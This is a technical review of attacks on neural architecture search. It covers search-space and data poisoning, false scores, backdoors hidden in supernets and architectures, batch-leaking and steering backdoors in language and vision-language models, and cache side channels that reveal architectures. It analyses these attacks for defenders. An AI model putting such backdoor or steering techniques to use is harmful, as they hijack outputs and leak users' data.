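
In *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021), Wu, Saxena and Jain attacked ENAS, in which a controller picks candidates from a supernet. They used the version that designs a whole network, here with 12 layers. For each layer, the controller picks one of five operations: two sizes of convolution, two kinds of pooling, and the identity, which passes its input along unchanged. The attacker only adds operations to this list and never sees the images.

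A single bad entry should do little harm, because the controller tries it, gets a poor reward and learns to avoid it. The team therefore added many copies of the same entry. If the controller picks at random, as it roughly does at the start, and the list has $q$ copies of a bad operation next to the five original ones, the chance of picking a bad one is

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{q}{5+q}.$$

With six copies, the chance that a given layer is bad is $6/11 \approx 0.55$, so an average network has six or seven bad layers out of 12. With 300 copies, it is $300/305 \approx 0.984$. The chance that all 12 layers are bad is then $0.984^{12} \approx 0.82$, so about four in five random candidates contain no useful operation.

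One of the bad operations was the identity. Another was dropout set to 90%, which randomly erases nine tenths of the values that pass through it. These are the test errors on CIFAR10, where the untouched search space gave 25.33%:

| Added operation | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 27.28% | 40.87% | 55.29% | 69.19% |
| 90% dropout | 34.68% | 50.61% | 73.70% | 82.07% |

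The team also added two transposed convolutions, which roughly undo the ordinary ones. With 50 copies of each, the error was 65.41%. They conclude that mixing different bad operations is more efficient than adding copies of one, but their figures for dropout don't support this. A mixture of 200 bad operations gave an error of 64.64%, which is lower than the error from 120 copies of dropout alone.

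Wu and colleagues blame the shared weights for the controller's failure to learn to avoid the bad copies, and the arithmetic supports them. When operations are picked at random, each useful one normally gets a fifth of a layer's training. With 300 bad copies on the list, it gets 1/305, which is 1/61 as much. A convolution with barely trained filters scores poorly, so the controller gets little extra reward for choosing it over a bad copy.

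The controller's settings probably matter too. They include a constant of 1.5 that, in standard ENAS code, keeps each operation's number between −1.5 and 1.5 before the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Even a controller that gave every useful operation the maximum and every bad copy the minimum would then pick a useful one only

$$\frac{5e^{1.5}}{5e^{1.5} + 300e^{-1.5}} \approx 25\%$$

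of the time. With six copies, the same controller could reach 94%. So a few copies are something the controller can learn its way around, and 300 are not.

The table may overstate the damage. Even without an attack, ENAS had an error of 25.33%, far above the roughly 3% its networks had in Yu and colleagues' comparison. The team describes no final training from scratch, so the errors probably come from the shared weights. If so, some of the 82% reflects badly trained weights rather than a bad architecture, and a customer who retrained the chosen network might recover some of the accuracy.

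### Two operations instead of 300

The same three researchers soon called 300 copies "unreasonable". Their follow-up student abstract, *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (Saxena, Wu and Jain, 2021), added just two operations. One was dropout set to 100%, which erases everything, and the other was a 3x3 convolution whose filter points are 50 pixels apart. CIFAR10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so eight of the nine points always fall outside the picture. The test error was 90.0%.

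That is exactly the error of a network that gives every CIFAR10 test image the same answer, since each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the set. It is also far higher than the error from either operation alone. Six copies of full dropout raised the error to 37.60%, and six of the stretched convolution raised it to 42.87%.

Saxena and colleagues expected full dropout to produce zeros or invalid numbers. An invalid number in the shared weights would ruin every candidate that uses them. I would normally read such a result as a crash in training rather than a bad choice by the controller, and this would explain why the controller failed to avoid two of the seven entries. The team did not test this explanation.

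The baseline is also unclear. The abstract gives the error without poisoning as 19.8% in one place and 25.33% in another, for the same search space. That gap doesn't matter next to 90%, but it makes small effects, such as the two-point rise from six extra identities, impossible to interpret.

A careful customer would notice either attack. The validation error rises along with the test error, to 83.7% with 300 copies of dropout and 90.1% with the two operations, so the failure is visible before anyone delivers a network. The customer could also spot the attack in the list, since few people would overlook 300 identical entries or an operation that erases its input. The identity is harder to spot there, because it belongs on the ENAS list and only the number of copies looks wrong.

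This makes the attack a form of sabotage. The hospital could lose a few weeks and the money it spent on the search, but it wouldn't end up with a bad network that looks good. Neither paper shows that an attacker could quietly lower accuracy by a point or two by adding a few mediocre operations. Adding one copy of each transposed convolution gave an error of 24.25%, slightly better than with no attack. When Yang and colleagues tried a deliberately worse list of operations in the DARTS space, accuracy barely changed.

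Both papers report attacks only on ENAS. Searches that train each candidate separately should be harder to spoil in this way, because a bad operation in one candidate can't damage the weights of another. An evolutionary search also rarely copies a network that scores badly.

### The worst architecture on an honest list

If nobody touches the search space, an attacker can still try to make the search choose badly from it. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, measured how bad the choice could get by running DARTS in reverse, so that each update to the architecture numbers $\alpha$ raised the loss instead of lowering it. They trained the resulting networks from scratch on CIFAR10 and averaged five runs:

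| How the architecture was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.20% |
| At random | 96.88% |
| DARTS in reverse | 93.46% |

The worst normal cell had no convolutions and consisted almost entirely of pooling steps, which can't learn features. The cell from the original DARTS study has four convolutions.

An attacker who makes the search no better than picking networks at random raises the customer's error by 0.32 percentage points here. To do more damage, the attacker has to steer the search towards bad networks, which raises the error by at most 3.74 points, from 2.80% to 6.54%. That is still a serious loss, because the error more than doubles.

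The search space sets the limit, which is only approximate because the reversed search may have missed the worst cell. The limit would be looser in a more varied space. In NAS-Bench-101, for example, a search that picked at random would finish about four points below the best network. A narrow space restricts both how much an honest search can gain and how much damage a saboteur can do.

### Altering the images

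Coalson and colleagues then tried to push DARTS towards those bad cells by altering its training images. They assume an attacker who knows the search method and the search space, and who plants images on websites where the customer collects data. The labels stay correct, and no pixel changes by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255, so a person checking the images should see nothing wrong.

The attack works on the gradients that DARTS uses to update $\alpha$. With $C$ as the set of convolutions and $\mathcal{L}$ as the loss on the altered images, the attacker changes the pixels to minimise

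$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{\text{connections}} \Big( \sum_{o \notin C} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_o} - \sum_{o \in C} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_o} \Big).$$

DARTS moves each $\alpha_o$ against its gradient, so a negative gradient strengthens the operation. On an ordinary image, a connection's convolution, pooling step and skip connection might have gradients of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The update then strengthens the convolution, and $L_{\text{adv}} = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4$. If the attacker can alter the image so that the gradients become 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls to −0.4 and the update strengthens pooling and the skip connection instead.

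The team adjusted the pixels in 250 steps, using either one trained supernet or six saved at different points in training. They ran DARTS on the poisoned data and then trained the chosen architecture from scratch on clean data, so the results show only the harm to the architecture. They also tried two simpler attacks, random noise and random wrong labels:

| Attack | 1% of images | 5% of images | 10% of images |
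|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted changes, one supernet | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Crafted changes, six supernets | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The crafted changes did no more harm than random noise, and neither clearly did any. One reason is that the poisoned images are outnumbered. In the example above, if 10% of the images have a gradient of 0.2 for the convolution and the other 90% have −0.2, the average is

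$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times (-0.2) = -0.16.$$

The convolution still gains, only a little more slowly. The poisoned images would need a gradient nine times as strong to cancel the effect of the clean ones, and the limit on pixel changes makes that difficult.

The crafted changes also fitted the attacker's supernets too closely. The customer's supernet has different weights, and DARTS randomly crops and flips images as it trains, so a pattern that works on the attacker's supernets may not work on the customer's.

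### Why wrong labels did more

Only the crudest attack, giving some of the data random wrong labels, was effective. With 5% of the labels wrong, DARTS chose architectures that averaged 96.20% accuracy, compared with 96.88% for architectures picked at random.

The worst cell from these runs had one convolution, and all its other operations were skip connections. Coalson and colleagues suggest that contradictory labels make the task itself more uncertain, and that DARTS then tends to select skip connections because they are less likely to add error. This is plausible because DARTS readily drifts towards skip connections even on clean data. Wrong labels also avoid a problem that the crafted changes had. Those changes needed to produce a particular gradient, and the clean images outweighed them.

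The size of the effect is uncertain, because accuracy varied much more between these runs than between the others, and 10% wrong labels did slightly less damage than 5%. The loss of about one point is also much smaller than the 3.74 points lost with the reversed search.

This attack is easy to detect if someone looks for it. In the hospital's case, 1,500 X-rays, or 5% of the training set, are wrongly labelled. If a radiologist rechecked 100 images at random, the chance of finding no wrong label would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The hospital should make that check even if it trusts everyone involved, because careless labelling would do the same damage.

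### Other search methods

The 2024 preprint tested only DARTS. The journal version, *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers four search methods, four poisoning attacks and both CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. Accuracy again fell only slightly, even with a lot of poisoned data. But the team points out that many searches promise a gain of only a few percentage points, and poisoning can remove much of that gain.

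Methods that train networks during the search were the least robust, because they rely most on the data. Training-free methods were the most robust, but the architectures they chose performed about as well as randomly chosen ones. A score such as the condition number $\kappa$ is computed without labels, so wrong labels can't change it, but it also misses the information in correct ones.

The journal version reports that some searches found better architectures for the CIFAR tasks, which include recognising animals and vehicles, when they used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This suggests that these searches probably take only rough guidance from their data. That protects them against poisoning, but it also weakens the case for paying to run a search on one's own X-rays.

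Broader AutoML tools may react more strongly, since they also choose the type of model and how to prepare the data. *Testing the Robustness of AutoML Systems* (2020) found that one such tool, TPOT, built rather different pipelines for clean, noisy and rotated data. The test didn't involve an attacker, and a different pipeline isn't necessarily worse.

Some AutoML systems keep learning from a stream of new data, which gives an attacker repeated chances to interfere. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested how wrong labels and added noise affect one such system for network traffic, and describes the poisoning of these systems as "sparsely studied". Its models are not neural architectures found by search, so its results are weak evidence of how poisoning would affect an architecture search.

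### False scores

Someone who controls the scores can spoil the search without touching the list or the images. The reversed DARTS search is the closest to a direct test of this, because flipping the objective has the same effect as reporting every good network as bad. That search produced a network 3.4 points worse than a random pick. The bugs in Woehrle and colleagues' grammar had a similar effect by accident.

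A dishonest contractor would more likely want a particular architecture to win than want the worst one to win. A bonus for that architecture alone is unlikely to work in a large space, because a search that tries 2,000 of $10^{18}$ candidates will almost certainly never propose it.

The contractor could get around this by rewarding partial matches. Suppose the favoured cell has eight operations and the trainer adds 0.25 points of accuracy for each one that a candidate shares. A full match gains two points and a candidate with three matches gains 0.75, so the controller is rewarded for moving towards the favoured cell one operation at a time. The bonus would also favour closer matches in an evolutionary search. Discarding the oldest network wouldn't help, because this bonus, unlike a lucky score, returns every time the program trains a copy.

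This fraud is hypothetical, and no one knows how large a bonus it would need in a real search. Research on poisoning other reinforcement-learning systems is only an analogy. *SleeperNets* (2024) implanted backdoors in agents trained for tasks such as simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, but did not attack an architecture search.

### Poisoning a supernet that stays in use

DARTS and ENAS discard the supernet's weights after the search, but some products keep them so that a device can switch between smaller and larger subnetworks as its needs change. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) poisons the weights of such a supernet so that a backdoor works only in subnetworks the attacker has chosen. Georgia Tech, where the work was done, reports a 99% success rate when the backdoor is active.

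A defender who tests one subnetwork will probably miss the backdoor. On average, Oygenblik and colleagues had to sample 66 subnetworks to detect the attack, and up to 250 when it was highly targeted. The hospital could avoid this backdoor by taking only the architecture and training new weights on clean data, because the attack changes only the weights.

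## Can a supplier hide a backdoor in the architecture itself?

A supplier can hide a backdoor in an architecture, and it can still work after the customer trains the network from scratch on clean data. Researchers have done this by adding structure that recognises a trigger. A second method uses a search to pick a vulnerable architecture made entirely of ordinary operations. The evidence for the second method is weaker, and the search may just be finding networks that are unusually easy to fool.

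### Why retraining may not help

A backdoor in the weights, like VillainNet's, disappears if the hospital trains the same architecture from random weights, because the backdoor exists only in the weights the supplier trained. Fine-tuning, which continues training the supplied weights on new data, may only weaken the backdoor.

Now suppose that the architecture contains a detector $d$, which outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and that the detector has no learned numbers. In the simplest case the whole network computes

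$$F(x) = (1 - d(x))\,f_w(x) + d(x)\,c,$$

where $f_w$ is an ordinary classifier with weights $w$, and $c$ is the answer the attacker wants. For a normal X-ray, $d(x) = 0$ and the output is $f_w(x)$. For an X-ray with a white square in the corner, $d(x) = 1$ and the output is $c$, whatever the weights are.

Training on clean images can't change this, because the detector $d$ stays at zero and never affects the error. Adding X-rays with the trigger and correct labels to the training set wouldn't help either. The effect of a weight on the output is $(1 - d)\,\partial f_w / \partial w$, which is zero when the trigger is present, so the network learns nothing from those images.

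This argument depends on the detector being nearly perfect. If it sometimes responds to ordinary images, it causes errors during training, and the other weights may learn to cancel its effect.

### Structure added by hand

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built the first backdoor of this kind for image classifiers. The trigger was a 3x3 checkerboard in the bottom left corner. They compared it with two backdoors in the weights, one made by poisoning the training data (BadNets) and one by editing the weights of a trained network. These are CIFAR10 accuracies when the customer uses the model exactly as delivered, for the best of 50 trained models per attack:

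| Attack | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Added structure | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The added structure and the poisoned data both reduce accuracy to about the level of chance, but the structural backdoor can survive further training by the customer. In one test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs and the customer fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The structural backdoor remained, while the edited weights lost their backdoor after one pass through the data and the poisoned model lost its backdoor gradually.

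The team then discarded all the weights and retrained each architecture on photographs of 12 celebrities. The two weight backdoors had no effect, but with the added structure, the trigger still reduced accuracy to chance. In one example, the network labelled every face as Will Smith.

The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith as the output, though, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes one output class from another before training. This design could only disrupt the network's answers. It also needed a direct route from the original image to a late layer, because the attacker can't predict what the trigger will look like after several layers with unknown weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has such a route.

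Two years later, *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these limits. The attacker in this paper can change only the file that defines the architecture. The customer trains the model on its own data, checks the accuracy, looks for obvious problems in the code and runs the model in an isolated environment. The paper shows that fixed operations can detect any chosen pattern and force the model to output a chosen class.

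They sorted the possible designs into 12 types by how the structure detects the trigger (two ways), how the signal travels through the network (three ways) and whether the attacker picks the answer. They built all 12 and trained them on CIFAR10. Every type had an attack success rate of 100% and lost no accuracy on clean images. When they trained a network with and without the backdoor from the same random seed, the weights were identical to the last bit.

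The 100% follows from the design, as in the formula above, so it is less surprising than it sounds. The measurements of added code and running time are more useful. The median type adds nine lines of code to a minimal implementation and makes the network 5.4% slower, which few customers would notice. One type took more than a hundred times as long to run, so no sensible attacker would use it.

A supplier can also add such a backdoor after training. Langford and colleagues loaded the weights of a trained ResNet-18 into backdoored versions of the same network, and accuracy stayed at about 93% when the detector was accurate. So customers who have read the architecture's code before training would still have to check the file they deploy.

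### Whether people notice

Langford and colleagues also tested whether people can spot these structures. Their 11 participants were five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates, all from one university computer science department. In the first part, participants saw pairs of architectures, had one minute to read each, and picked the one they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they picked it in 12 of 36 choices. They mostly gave reasons such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

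In the second part, the researchers warned the participants that backdoors might be present and gave them two minutes per architecture. The participants identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 viewings (37%), but they also suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 viewings of clean architectures. They most often suspected a standard piece of code that downloads trained weights.

The results depended heavily on the architecture. Participants found one backdoor in four of five viewings and another in one of eight. Langford and colleagues describe the study as anecdotal evidence because it was so small. Two minutes is also far less time than a paid reviewer would spend. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, wrongly attributes the 37% to "professional reviewers", which makes the result sound more alarming than it is.

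The same survey discusses possible cases outside the laboratory. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has flagged public model files with patterns typical of architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these files only as suspicious, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the flagged parts. The survey's introduction links all 352,000 of Guardian's findings to such patterns, but a later passage suggests that this figure covers unsafe or suspicious findings of every kind.

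### Leaks between users in one batch

Most structural backdoors change the answer to the attacker's own input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can also reach other people's inputs. A host usually processes several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Each user's output should depend only on that user's input, but a malicious structure can break this separation when one request in the batch contains the trigger.

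Küchler and colleagues describe three attacks on language models:

- In a "get" attack, the attacker receives the output meant for another user.
- In a "set" attack, the attacker controls the output that another user receives.
- In a "steer" attack, the structure shifts the model's internal values so that it tends to behave in a chosen way, for example by refusing a request or repeating the user's question in its answer.

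The first two copy values from one place in the batch to another, so they work whenever the trigger does, and the team ran no separate experiments on them. Steering is less certain to work. The team tested it on three language models with 2 to 8 billion weights, trying to make each model repeat the user's question. With the best choice of layer, the models did this 88%, 100% and 99% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. With a poor choice of layer, the first model did it only 7% of the time. This is little protection, because the attacker can try all the layers before releasing the model.

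To steal a user's input, the attacker has to steer the model into repeating it and also break the separation between users, so that the repeated text comes back to the attacker. The attacker doesn't decide who shares a batch, so it would be hard to target one patient at one hospital and easier to collect whatever is in the batch. Küchler and colleagues expect the method to work on image classifiers too, in which case a host that serves several hospitals could leak one hospital's results to another.

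Some leakage happens by accident. The team checked 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, with a program that traces which inputs can affect which outputs. They proved that 361 files kept users separate for the input sizes tested, and found 269 that did not. All the leaks came from an operation that compresses numbers according to the largest and smallest values in the batch, so one user's data slightly affects another's. These leaks would be difficult to exploit, but they show that a connection between users can go unnoticed in ordinary software.

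Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, are the target in Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Their structure looks for a chosen word or character in the text. If it finds one, it adds a fixed set of numbers $s$ to the model's internal values $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + s\,T(x),$$

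where $T(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker calculates $s$ by comparing the model's average internal values on two small sets of prompts, one with the unwanted content and one without. Briglia and colleagues report that this can alter answers about images, bring harmful content into generated pictures and change search rankings. One altered component, such as a text encoder, can affect every product that reuses it.

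These two attacks apply to a different situation from the hospital's. Briglia's numbers $s$ come from a particular trained model, and Küchler's detector compares a model's internal values with a number calculated from that same model. Retraining from scratch would change those internal values and probably disable both attacks. The attacks mainly threaten customers who download a trained model, which is how most organisations obtain large ones. The evidence that a backdoor survives full retraining comes from the two earlier studies of image classifiers.

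### Searching for a vulnerable architecture

All of these attacks add something to the network that a careful reader could in principle find. A search might avoid this by choosing a vulnerable combination of normal parts. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried this by changing the objective of DARTS to favor architectures that did well on clean images and badly on images with a fixed trigger. The effect was too small to change many predictions, and fine-tuning removed it within a few passes. They blamed the search space, which they thought was too simple to contain a trigger detector.

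*The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2023) describes a more successful attempt, called EVAS. The attacker gives the customer only an architecture, claiming that a good search produced it. The customer may train it on clean data and apply any defences it likes.

EVAS has no fixed trigger. A second neural network, the trigger generator, produces a different alteration for each image. It outputs a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly to change the image, and a pattern $p$, which gives the new values. The altered image is

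$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The attacker trains the generator until the altered images fall into a class of the attacker's choice.

The search therefore looks for architectures against which a generator would learn quickly. Training a classifier and then a generator for every candidate would take too long, so EVAS connects an untrained generator to an untrained classifier and calculates $\kappa$, the condition number of the neural tangent kernel, for the generator's weights. A low $\kappa$ predicts that the generator will be easy to train. EVAS averages $\kappa$ over random starting weights for the classifier, so that the result reflects the architecture rather than one set of weights.

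To check this score, the team trained 900 random architectures and a generator for each. Architectures with a low $\kappa$ tended to have a high attack success rate. $\kappa$ had little correlation with accuracy on clean images, which was between 80% and 95% for most of the architectures. An attacker can therefore look for vulnerable architectures without ending up with obviously inaccurate ones.

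The search uses a version of regularized evolution that favours low $\kappa$ instead of high accuracy. It runs in NATS-Bench's space of 15,625 cells, all of which consist of ordinary operations.

### What EVAS achieved

The search on CIFAR10 produced one architecture, which the team then tested on three datasets. ImageNet16 is a set of ImageNet pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, in 120 classes. The comparison networks were ResNet-18 and two random cells from the same space. The figures for fine-tuning and retraining come from *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, the preprint of the same work. This is the attack success rate:

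| Dataset and training | EVAS | ResNet-18 | Random 1 | Random 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, attacker's own model | 81.51% | 59.73% | 53.21% | 47.04% |
| CIFAR10, fine-tuned | 74.40% | 53.87% | 45.81% | 45.16% |
| CIFAR10, retrained from scratch | 64.57% | 31.15% | 39.72% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR100, attacker's own model | 60.97% | 53.53% | 42.41% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR100, fine-tuned | 53.50% | 50.42% | 38.91% | 25.41% |
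| CIFAR100, retrained from scratch | 49.47% | 44.39% | 35.80% | 39.24% |
| ImageNet16, attacker's own model | 55.83% | 42.28% | 37.45% | 32.15% |

The EVAS architecture is the most vulnerable in every row. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images was 94.26%, below ResNet-18's 96.10% but above the two random cells, which both reached about 92%. It was also less accurate than ResNet-18 on CIFAR100 (71.54% against 78.10%) and ImageNet16 (45.92% against 47.62%). A customer who compared it only with other cells from the search space would think it was a good architecture, but also training ResNet-18 would give them a reason to reject it, even if they didn't suspect an attack.

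The preprint also tested three defences designed for backdoors in weights:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small change can force on any image. It treats a score above 2 as suspicious, and the EVAS networks scored between 0.6 and 0.9.
- STRIP blends each incoming image with a clean one and checks whether the answer stays the same, as it would with a strong trigger. It did no better than guessing.
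- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that the network rarely uses and then fine-tunes it. The attack still succeeded on 72.56% of CIFAR10 images, but on ImageNet16 its success fell from 55.83% to 32.57%.

The preprint's claim that Fine-Pruning affects EVAS even less than it affects ResNet-18 is true only on CIFAR100. On CIFAR10 the two lost almost the same amount, and on ImageNet16 EVAS lost 23 points while ResNet-18 lost 15.

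In another test, the attacker also poisoned the customer's fine-tuning data. Altering 0.01% of it, the equivalent of three of the hospital's 30,000 training X-rays, raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The preprint reports this only for the EVAS architecture. Poisoned images can put an ordinary backdoor into the weights of any network, so the test doesn't show that the architecture helped.

### A backdoor or an unusually sensitive network?

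EVAS is arguably a backdoor because the attacker selects the weakness on purpose, knows how to use it and keeps much of the advantage when the customer retrains. On CIFAR10, attacks on the retrained EVAS network succeeded about twice as often as attacks on a retrained ResNet-18. Langford and colleagues accept the label and cite the work as showing that a search can discover architectural backdoors.

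The comparison networks are a problem for this view. An attack that relies on a backdoor should work much better on a network that has the backdoor than on one that doesn't. In Bober-Irizar's test, the checkerboard reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by less than four points and the backdoored network's by 70. But the EVAS generator fools ResNet-18, which has no planted backdoor, on 60% of CIFAR10 images. Most of the 81.51% therefore comes from the generator, and choosing the architecture adds about 22 points.

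The attacker also trains the generator against a network that has learned nothing unusual. By default, this network is a classifier trained on clean data, and the generator learns to fool it with a separate alteration for each image. The altered images are therefore adversarial examples. The retraining test is a transfer attack, because it uses these images on a second network that was trained separately.

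This would also explain why the defences failed. Neural Cleanse and STRIP look for one pattern that works on many images, as the preprint acknowledges, and EVAS has no such pattern. A clean network attacked with adversarial examples would probably pass both tests for the same reason, so passing them is poor evidence that something is hidden in the architecture.

The retraining results don't fully support the claim that the attack is "agnostic" to retraining. On CIFAR10, EVAS kept 79% of its original success rate after retraining, but the second random cell kept 96%. On CIFAR100, EVAS kept 81%, slightly less than any of the three comparison networks. The attack still works best on the EVAS network after retraining, mostly because its success rate there was higher to begin with, rather than because the weakness survives retraining unusually well.

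Another result is hard to interpret. The team tried every combination of 1x1 and 3x3 filters in the cell's five convolutions, which gives 32 architectures. Attack success rates for these architectures ranged from 48% to 87% and averaged 60%, the same as ResNet-18's. The architecture with the 87% rate is almost certainly the original, since the two have the same clean accuracy to two decimal places, although the main results give the original's attack success rate as 81.51%. Changing the filter size in any one of its convolutions reduced the rate to between 48% and 60%.

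Pang and colleagues suspect that particular combinations of convolutions form "shortcuts" that recognise trigger patterns. If so, the shortcut depends on all five convolutions at once. The result could also be due to chance, because training a generator is noisy, the tables give only one figure per architecture, and the highest of many noisy results will look exceptional. The retrained network's lead on CIFAR10 suggests that some of the effect is real, but repeated runs with new generators would show how much.

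Existing data could also narrow the dispute. Jung and colleagues have already attacked every distinct network in this search space with ordinary adversarial examples. If the EVAS architecture is unusually weak against those attacks too, the search has found general sensitivity. If it is about average against them and weak only against trigger generators, the case for a backdoor is much stronger. On the present evidence, "an architecture chosen because it is easy to fool" is a more accurate description than "a backdoor".

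Bober-Irizar's search failed with a fixed trigger, while EVAS succeeded with a flexible one. This also fits the idea that EVAS's success comes mostly from the generator, although the two searches used different spaces and scores, so the comparison isn't clean. Pang and colleagues themselves argue that a fixed trigger needs a hand-built detector. They are wrong to add that such a detector needs poisoned training data, because Bober-Irizar's detector worked in networks that the customer had trained honestly.

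### What the customer has to accept

For the hospital, the two methods pose different risks:

| | Structure added by hand | Architecture chosen by EVAS |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the network | A trigger detector and a path for its signal | Only ordinary operations |
| Success on CIFAR10 after training from scratch | 100% in Langford's tests | 64.57% |
| Loss of clean accuracy | None in Langford's tests | 1.8 points compared with ResNet-18 |
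| What the attacker needs later | The fixed trigger | A generator trained for that architecture and similar data |
| What the customer must accept | Code that nobody has read closely | An architecture that nobody has compared with alternatives |

The handmade backdoor is far more effective than the EVAS one and easier to use. An attacker could put the same small mark on any X-ray, and wouldn't need a computer at the time if the mark is physical and the detector still recognises it in the image. An EVAS attacker has to alter the digital file using a generator trained on data like the hospital's. An attacker who has such data and can change the file could also try ordinary adversarial examples, which already work well on most networks.

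The handmade backdoor is also the one that leaves evidence in the architecture. A list limited to the five NATS-Bench operations keeps a trigger detector out of the searched cell, but the supplier usually also writes the fixed parts of the network, such as the first layer, the steps between stacks of cells and the final classifier. A detector could be placed there instead. A list of permitted operations protects the hospital only if it covers the whole network, including the version that finally runs.

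That list doesn't protect against EVAS, because the EVAS architecture is on it. The hospital could instead change one convolution in the delivered cell and retrain it. In the preprint's tests, this lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points and removed the advantage gained by the attacker's search. Trigger generators trained for the changed cells still worked about half the time, as did those trained for networks that no attacker had chosen.

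## Can data or the discovered architecture leak?

Both can leak. Researchers have worked out the exact structure of a network found by architecture search by taking timing measurements on a processor they shared with it, though attacks on current GPUs have so far only identified known models or revealed a few features, such as the number of layers. The customer's data are most exposed to whoever runs the search. Even an operator who sees only the candidate networks' scores can learn something about the patients whose data produced them.

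### What a thief would gain

The value of an architecture depends largely on how hard it was to find. The search for NASNet took 2,000 GPU-days, and anyone who learned its structure could train it on their own data without repeating the search. The hospital's search would cost about \$12,680 by Google's estimate, and in a search space like that of DARTS, a thief could do nearly as well by picking an architecture at random. Theft therefore mainly concerns companies that sell architectures or models built on them.

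A stolen architecture also helps with other attacks. An attacker who wants to copy a model from its answers, or find out whose data it was trained on, usually trains substitute networks first. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas point out in *Cache Telepathy* (USENIX Security 2020) that each wrong guess at the architecture can waste hours or days of training.

### How a shared processor reveals the operations

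Two customers' programs often run on the same physical machine in a public cloud. Neither can read the other's memory, but they share the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used code and data. Loading something from the cache is faster than loading it from main memory, so a program can find out what is in the cache by timing its own requests.

The Flush+Reload attack uses the processor's cache to see which functions another program runs. The attacker picks a line of code in a library that both programs share, such as the start of PyTorch's convolution function, removes it from the cache, waits, and loads it again. If the line loads quickly, the other program has used it in the meantime. Repeating this for several functions produces a trace, which is a timed list of the operations that ran. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used such traces to recover eight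 features of the architecture across 13 networks.

Flush+Reload works only if the two programs share memory, and Yan and colleagues say that most cloud providers have switched off the feature that makes this possible. Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. The spying program fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks which pieces the other program has pushed out.

Yan and colleagues also showed how to recover the sizes of layers. Software usually performs a convolution by multiplying two matrices, which it cuts into blocks that fit in the cache. A spy who counts the blocks can estimate the size of each matrix. If a layer receives $D$ channels and its filters are $R$ pixels wide, one matrix has $D \times R^2$ rows, so

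$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\text{rows}}{D}}.$$

With 64 channels and 576 rows, $R = \sqrt{576/64} = 3$. A rough count is often enough. If the spy knows only that there are between 500 and 700 rows, $R$ must still be 3, because 576 is the only number in that range that is 64 times a perfect square.

This reduced the number of possible architectures from more than $5.4 \times 10^{12}$ to 16 for VGG-16, and from more than $6 \times 10^{46}$ to 512 for ResNet-50. Results depend on the victim's software. Yan and colleagues reported in their 2018 preprint that with a different matrix multiplication library, 64 possibilities remained for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50. Both networks were well-known human designs, so these tests did not show that the method works on a new architecture.

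### Recovering a searched network

In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) attacked ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier found by architecture search. Their attacker rents a virtual machine on the same computer as the victim and uses Flush+Reload, a cache side-channel attack. One trace is enough to reconstruct the architecture, because the network runs the same operations for every image.

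The trace gives the order of the operations but not the connections between them. An addition shows that two branches have met, but not where the second one began. Hong and colleagues' program lists every set of connections that could have produced the trace, then rejects those whose layer sizes don't fit the timings. In one layer, the spy counted 143 matrix multiplications. Designers normally use an even number of channels, so the layer probably had 142 or 144, and the true number was 144.

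The list of possible networks would be far too long without some knowledge of the search space. Hong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows this space, including that no block contains more than nine operations. They looked for repeated sequences of up to that length, which left 180,224 possible networks. Only one fitted the timings, and it matched the real architecture exactly.

The reconstruction took 12 CPU-hours. Hong and colleagues compare this with 40,000 GPU-hours for a search from scratch, but that figure is for NASNet. The ProxylessNAS search took 200 GPU-hours, starting from the hand-designed MobileNetV2, so the attack still saves time, but much less than the comparison suggests.

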